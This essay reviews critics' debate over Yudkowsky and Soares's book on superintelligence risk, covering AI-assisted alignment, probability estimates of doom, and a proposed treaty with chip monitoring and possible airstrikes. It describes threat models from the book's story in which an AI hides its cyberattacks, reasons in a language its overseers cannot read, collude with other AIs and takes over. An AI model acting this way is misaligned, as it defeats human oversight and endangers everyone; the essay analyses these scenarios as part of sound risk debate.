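Kraus thinks that help from AI with alignment research is perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would be too intelligent and dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out AIs that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

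AIs could help enormously. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, supposes that AIs on the level of top human experts do 3 million years' worth of labour per year and spend a fifth of it on alignment. In two months, they would do 3,000,000 × 0.2 × 2/12, or 100,000 years of expert work on alignment. But he assumes for the calculation that these AIs are already almost perfectly aligned, even on open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. Without that assumption, people might be unable to tell the good work from the bad.

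Kraus finds the story's world seriously implausible. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Anthropic itself reported the break-ins by Claude models, which supports Kraus on the last point, but those models, unlike Sable, did not try to hide what they were doing.

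Kraus expects disruptions that everyone can see before superintelligence arrives, such as job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism, and he thinks public alarm could push governments to act. The supplement plays this down on the grounds that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take a whole book to assess such a sweeping statement. Harms makes the more specific claim that developers already notice a steady trickle of warning signs, but that these are not blatant enough to make most of them change course. This describes 2025 fairly, but it leaves open how people would react to a much larger failure.

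### Could a misaligned superintelligence win?

Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes. Galvanic could have stopped when Sable began to think in a language its tools could not read. AI companies could guard their weights better, and laboratories could guard their equipment. Cheap, fast AIs could check everything a stronger AI writes for signs of malice. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AIs with their own reasons to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side, and that they might collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that even imperfect alignment could prevent collusion on that scale.

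Collier doubts the biology on which the story depends. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do such bioengineering without many rounds of real-world experiments, which take a long time to set up. Simulations may be too crude and existing data too thin, however intelligent the AI is. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data, to build in wide margins for error and to use its first experiments to make faster laboratories.

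Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how much of biology an extremely capable mind could work out from existing data. Slow experiments would delay an AI, but the delay would save people only if somebody noticed what the experiments were for, and an AI that everyone trusted could run them openly as medical research. Mowshowitz thinks the story makes Sable's task harder than it would be in reality, because people will probably put an AI in charge without being pushed.

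Marcus objects that the story depends on many improbable events, and the chance of all of them happening is tiny. For example, if five steps each have an even chance, all five succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz replies that Sable does not need any particular chain of events to hold, because it tries many routes, keeps backups and expects some of its plans to fail. With 100 independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, at least one succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying probabilities is a fair objection to the book's argument, whose steps must all be true, but a much weaker one to a story about an opponent that can try again.

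However, Mowshowitz assumes in his answer that a failed attempt leaves the AI free to try again. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop the AI for good. If the AI keeps trying until it wins or people stop it, its chance of winning is s / (s + (1 − s)d). With s at 3 per cent, that chance is about 76 per cent if d is 1 per cent, 24 per cent if d is 10 per cent, and 6 per cent if d is 50 per cent.

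Marcus expects people to fight back, and the value of d depends on how hard they do. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects people to shut down the server farms at the first sign of trouble has not been paying attention to the world in 2025. He adds that a superintelligence would choose its attempts with people's reactions in mind. He may be right about 2025, but people's response to an actual attack is much harder to predict.

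## Does a lower risk of doom weaken the case for a worldwide halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work before anyone has an AI that could attack, rather than rely on people fighting back. Most reviewers who think the danger is smaller also reject this halt. But a lower estimate does not by itself settle whether a halt is justified, since airlines ground aircraft over risks far below 98 per cent.

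### What the halt would involve

The book proposes an international treaty under which members would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs to places where observers from several countries could monitor it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review, the authors suggest making it a crime for anyone to keep more than eight of the most advanced 2024 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI) without monitoring. They set the limit low because, they say, nobody knows how to calculate how many would be fatal.

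They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, because a limit on chips would not stay effective for long otherwise. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years eight chips would do what 256 do now. They want to stop work that could lead to superintelligence, so the summary in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, that all AI research must stop immediately, is too broad. People could keep today's chatbots, and the book's online supplement allows supervised exceptions for medical AI.

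Treaty members would use force only as a last resort. Suppose a nuclear power outside the treaty starts building a data centre to advance AI. The members would tell it that the project frightens them, ask it to stop, and offer it membership with the same rights and monitoring as everyone else. If it went ahead, they would destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even if it threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. The authors reason that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

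Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask any country to stop alone and fall behind. According to a summary by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, reprinted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they recommend that those who are not persuaded at least prepare the means to halt later. They consider this a worthwhile but insufficient first step.

### What the reviewers' numbers measure

Several critics have put numbers on the danger, but they were not all estimating the same thing.

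| Whose estimate | Figure | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, as a range for the general view he defends | 1 to 40% | Existential catastrophe through AI takeover |
| MacAskill, for himself | 1 to 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the definition |
| Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone |
| Scott Alexander, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it | About 33% | "Doom", with no further definition |
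| Yudkowsky, as Harms guesses it | About 99% | Existential catastrophe, if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment |

Only the last figure assumes, as the book's title does, that somebody builds a superintelligence. The others, as far as their definitions go, also allow for the possibility that nobody does. A person who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but also certain that governments would ban it in time, would report a risk near zero. Low estimates that allow for this possibility are therefore weak evidence against a ban.

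Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general readers, as Collier notes with some regret, though they are much less sure of its main premise. Mowshowitz does not call for a worldwide halt. He is not convinced that it is the only way, but he wants governments to start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they need one.

### Bentham's Bulldog's chain of chances

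Bentham's Bulldog gets to 2.6 per cent by listing five things that could prevent disaster and estimating the chance that each would work if everything above it in the table had failed.

| What prevents disaster | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
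| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He still calls it insane that the world accepts such a risk, and compares it to riding in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel. He separately estimates a chance of perhaps 8 per cent that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, mainly accusing Bentham's Bulldog of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages, giving each a middling probability and overlooking other routes to the same outcome. Splitting can also make an event look likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent feels reasonable for a year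 nobody knows much about. The chance that humanity dies within the century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated this objection and pointed out that each of his chances already assumes the earlier failures. Harms thinks he did not take those failures seriously enough. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for trusting better alignment methods include shaping an AI's drives by reinforcement and training it in many environments, which is much of what ordinary training would already have tried. Harms seems right about this. If the chance that better methods work falls from 70 to 40 per cent once ordinary training has failed, the total risk of doom doubles to 5.2 per cent.

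The 60 per cent for a shutdown is also doubtful. Harms says the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep a technology that already exists banned more or less for good. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, all five happen about a third of the time, which raises the total further, to 8.7 per cent. Harms is teasing, since he objects to this method. But two fairly modest changes have more than tripled the answer, so the difference between 2.6 per cent and 9 per cent is not reliable.

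His best point is that Bentham's Bulldog lowers his estimate of doom by counting a global ban in two places, as a reason why nobody might build superintelligence and as a response to a near miss, although neither makes superintelligence any safer. If somebody builds it and nobody shuts it down, Bentham's Bulldog's own figures put the risk at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 per cent. Harms says that anyone who puts the risk below 5 per cent, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is above that threshold when the possibility of a ban is left out.

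None of this puts the risk of doom near 99 per cent. Harms would replace the five stages with two questions, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether it might be fine if they do, and he gives good reasons to worry about the second. He first took Bentham's Bulldog to be trusting a single training method based on human ratings, but corrected himself after a commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog meant current methods in general.

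### MacAskill and Bensinger

In one sentence of his review, MacAskill rejected a worldwide halt as extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful if done badly, and a distraction from concrete technical and political measures. He thought it could do harm because stopping those in the lead would let others catch up, so more competitors would be racing if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

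Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MacAskill's optimism depends on several disputed premises all being true, including that progress stays gradual and that even the least careful companies behave responsibly. He found it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in the whole set. He argued that this leaves at least a one in ten chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with that chance of crashing.

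Bensinger misread much of MacAskill's position, though. He thought MacAskill was more or less asking governments to sit back, opposed monitoring of computing power, wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, and expected little acceleration from AIs that do AI research. MacAskill denied all of this. His best guess is that once AI fully automates the research, three to five years of progress will happen in one, and he considers governing that period the key challenge. He conceded that he had worded his sentence about the halt poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that the review lacked alarm. He added that the option to slow AI down in future would be "extremely valuable". Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident in his reading.

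MacAskill goes back and forth on whether faster AI progress now is good or bad, and leans slightly towards good. An intelligence explosion that starts earlier would have fewer chips to run on, so it might go more slowly, and society would start paying attention sooner. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose a halt now, whatever he thinks about having the option to halt later.

MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a one in ten chance of ruin, and that he had not been arguing against that figure. Shlegeris told Bensinger much the same. He agreed that weaker claims, such as that companies are reckless and governments should get involved, matter most for decisions, but said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre the book on a far stronger claim and that a reviewer may judge them on it. Harms defends the book by saying that a short work for the public cannot hold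 all the evidence behind Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as those two has made a mistake. This is sensible advice, and it fits his concession to Collier that the book does not show doom to be certain.

MacAskill and Shlegeris therefore have the stronger argument about the book itself. Bensinger's plane analogy is harder to dismiss as a guide to policy, but it assumes that the passengers can simply stay on the ground, which MacAskill doubts. He prefers an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many measures that each help a bit, including some to slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that talk of certain doom draws people away from such measures or makes them give up. He describes a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought the idea stupid.

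Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 2 per cent chance of success and would remove the whole risk if it succeeded, while the same effort spent on smaller measures would certainly remove a tenth of the risk. The smaller measures are then five times as good, whether the risk is 5 per cent or 95. If they would remove only a hundredth of it, the campaign is twice as good, again at any level of risk. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends on how much the smaller measures would achieve, not on the size of the danger, and the two sides disagree sharply about how much that is. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris expects many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives, and wants most of the effort to go into using them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such work to fall short however much of it people do.

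One commenter asked MacAskill how his small measures could add up to a delay of decades, and why proposing a plan that would work could not be one of them. This is a fair question, because people can campaign for a treaty and fund alignment research at the same time unless the campaign drives others away. A single conversation with a donor is weak evidence that it does.

### What a halt would cost

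The size of the danger matters much more when it is weighed against harms unrelated to AI's goals, such as economic damage. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think the limit on chips is impossible to implement and expect it would "tank the global economy". Harms asks how it would do so. The supplement puts the price of a leading AI chip in mid-2025 at about $30,000, so a private owner could hold over $200,000 worth before the chips had to be monitored. Existing AI tools would keep working. People might miss out on gains from the next generation of AI, but that would not make them poorer. Harms accepts that shares in Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, would fall, as presumably would shares in other technology companies.

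He probably makes this sound too painless. So much of the stock market depends on AI investment that people well outside the technology companies could lose jobs and savings in a sudden halt. Still, even at a low estimate, the danger outweighs a recession. A 2.6 per cent risk to eight billion people amounts to about 208 million expected victims, including those who lose all power over their future as well as those who die. A halt that removed only a tenth of that risk would lower the expected number by about 21 million.

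The risk of war is the more serious objection. In *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, Ball (2025) argues that the plan would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war, and so of causing the extinction it is meant to prevent. He doubts that the great powers would trust one another to keep to the treaty, or that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Ball does not mention the requests and the offer of treaty membership that would come before any strike. Mowshowitz replies to objections of this kind that this treaty, like any other, needs enforcement. But most treaties do not provide for bombing a nuclear power that never signed them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that they would go ahead even in the face of a nuclear threat.

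Whether a strike on a data centre could be justified depends heavily on how likely doom is. Suppose the strike has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and without it the data centre has a 20 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence. The strike's expected death toll is then a tenth of humanity. If a superintelligence is 98 per cent likely to kill everyone, the expected toll of leaving the data centre alone is almost a fifth, so the strike is the lesser evil. If that likelihood is 5 per cent, the expected toll of leaving the data centre alone is a hundredth, and the strike is ten times worse.

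A lower risk therefore weakens the case for airstrikes far more than the case for monitoring chips. It also makes the threat of airstrikes less believable. A government that puts the danger at 5 per cent may not risk its cities to prevent it, and the country building the data centre would know that. Members could try to withhold chips instead. That would take better controls than the United States had in 2025, when it could not keep even its most valuable chips from being sold to China, as Piper points out in The Argument.

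### Waiting for a clearer warning

Piper thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that the world must act before it sees more warning signs. Many people who worry about extinction would rather study AI as it grows more powerful and support strict regulation once the danger is clear. Yudkowsky regards this as a pretence of maturity, and argues that an airline that thought a plane had a 50% chance of crashing would ground it before calling in engineers. Piper replies that waiting for proof is unacceptable only if a company might suddenly create superintelligence by accident, and she finds that claim the weakest part of the book's case.

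She also doubts that governments will give up the wealth AI could bring without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful because he expects an accident worse than Chernobyl before any AI can take over, and Chernobyl turned countries against nuclear power. Harms answers that the world never shut down its nuclear plants and is still building new ones. He thinks that after an attack with an AI-made bioweapon, governments would more likely close civilian projects, spend heavily on state-controlled ones and race each other.

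Nobody can know in advance which of them is right. But to act quickly on a warning, if one comes, governments will need to know already where the chips are and have inspectors and a draft treaty ready. Mowshowitz asks for this preparation, which also fits MacAskill's wish for an option to slow down and is the least that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Piper is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than her criticism suggests. She says no company has the right to gamble with humanity's future, and that the United States should forbid building superintelligence and work with other countries to prevent it elsewhere.

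### Is a halt politically impossible?

In 2025, MacAskill called the halt extremely unlikely, but American public opinion was less of an obstacle than that might suggest. In a Pew survey that Piper cites in The Argument, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share had been growing. This fits Yudkowsky's belief that the public would welcome a tougher message than most campaigners dare to give. But people can worry about AI without wanting a ban on research, let alone airstrikes.

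A treaty also needs willing governments, and the evidence that they are willing is thinner. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, acknowledged that superintelligence carries risks, and Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Yudkowsky and Soares cite both statements, though they consider Xi's a weak signal. Mowshowitz sees many signs that China is open to an agreement, which he thinks makes sense because China is behind in AI. He regards the United States as the biggest obstacle and also expects serious problems of trust.

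Two statements from 2023 fall far short of a treaty, and MacAskill's forecast looks right for the full proposal, which includes a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres. An agreement to count and monitor advanced chips would require much less of governments, and MacAskill does not oppose it.
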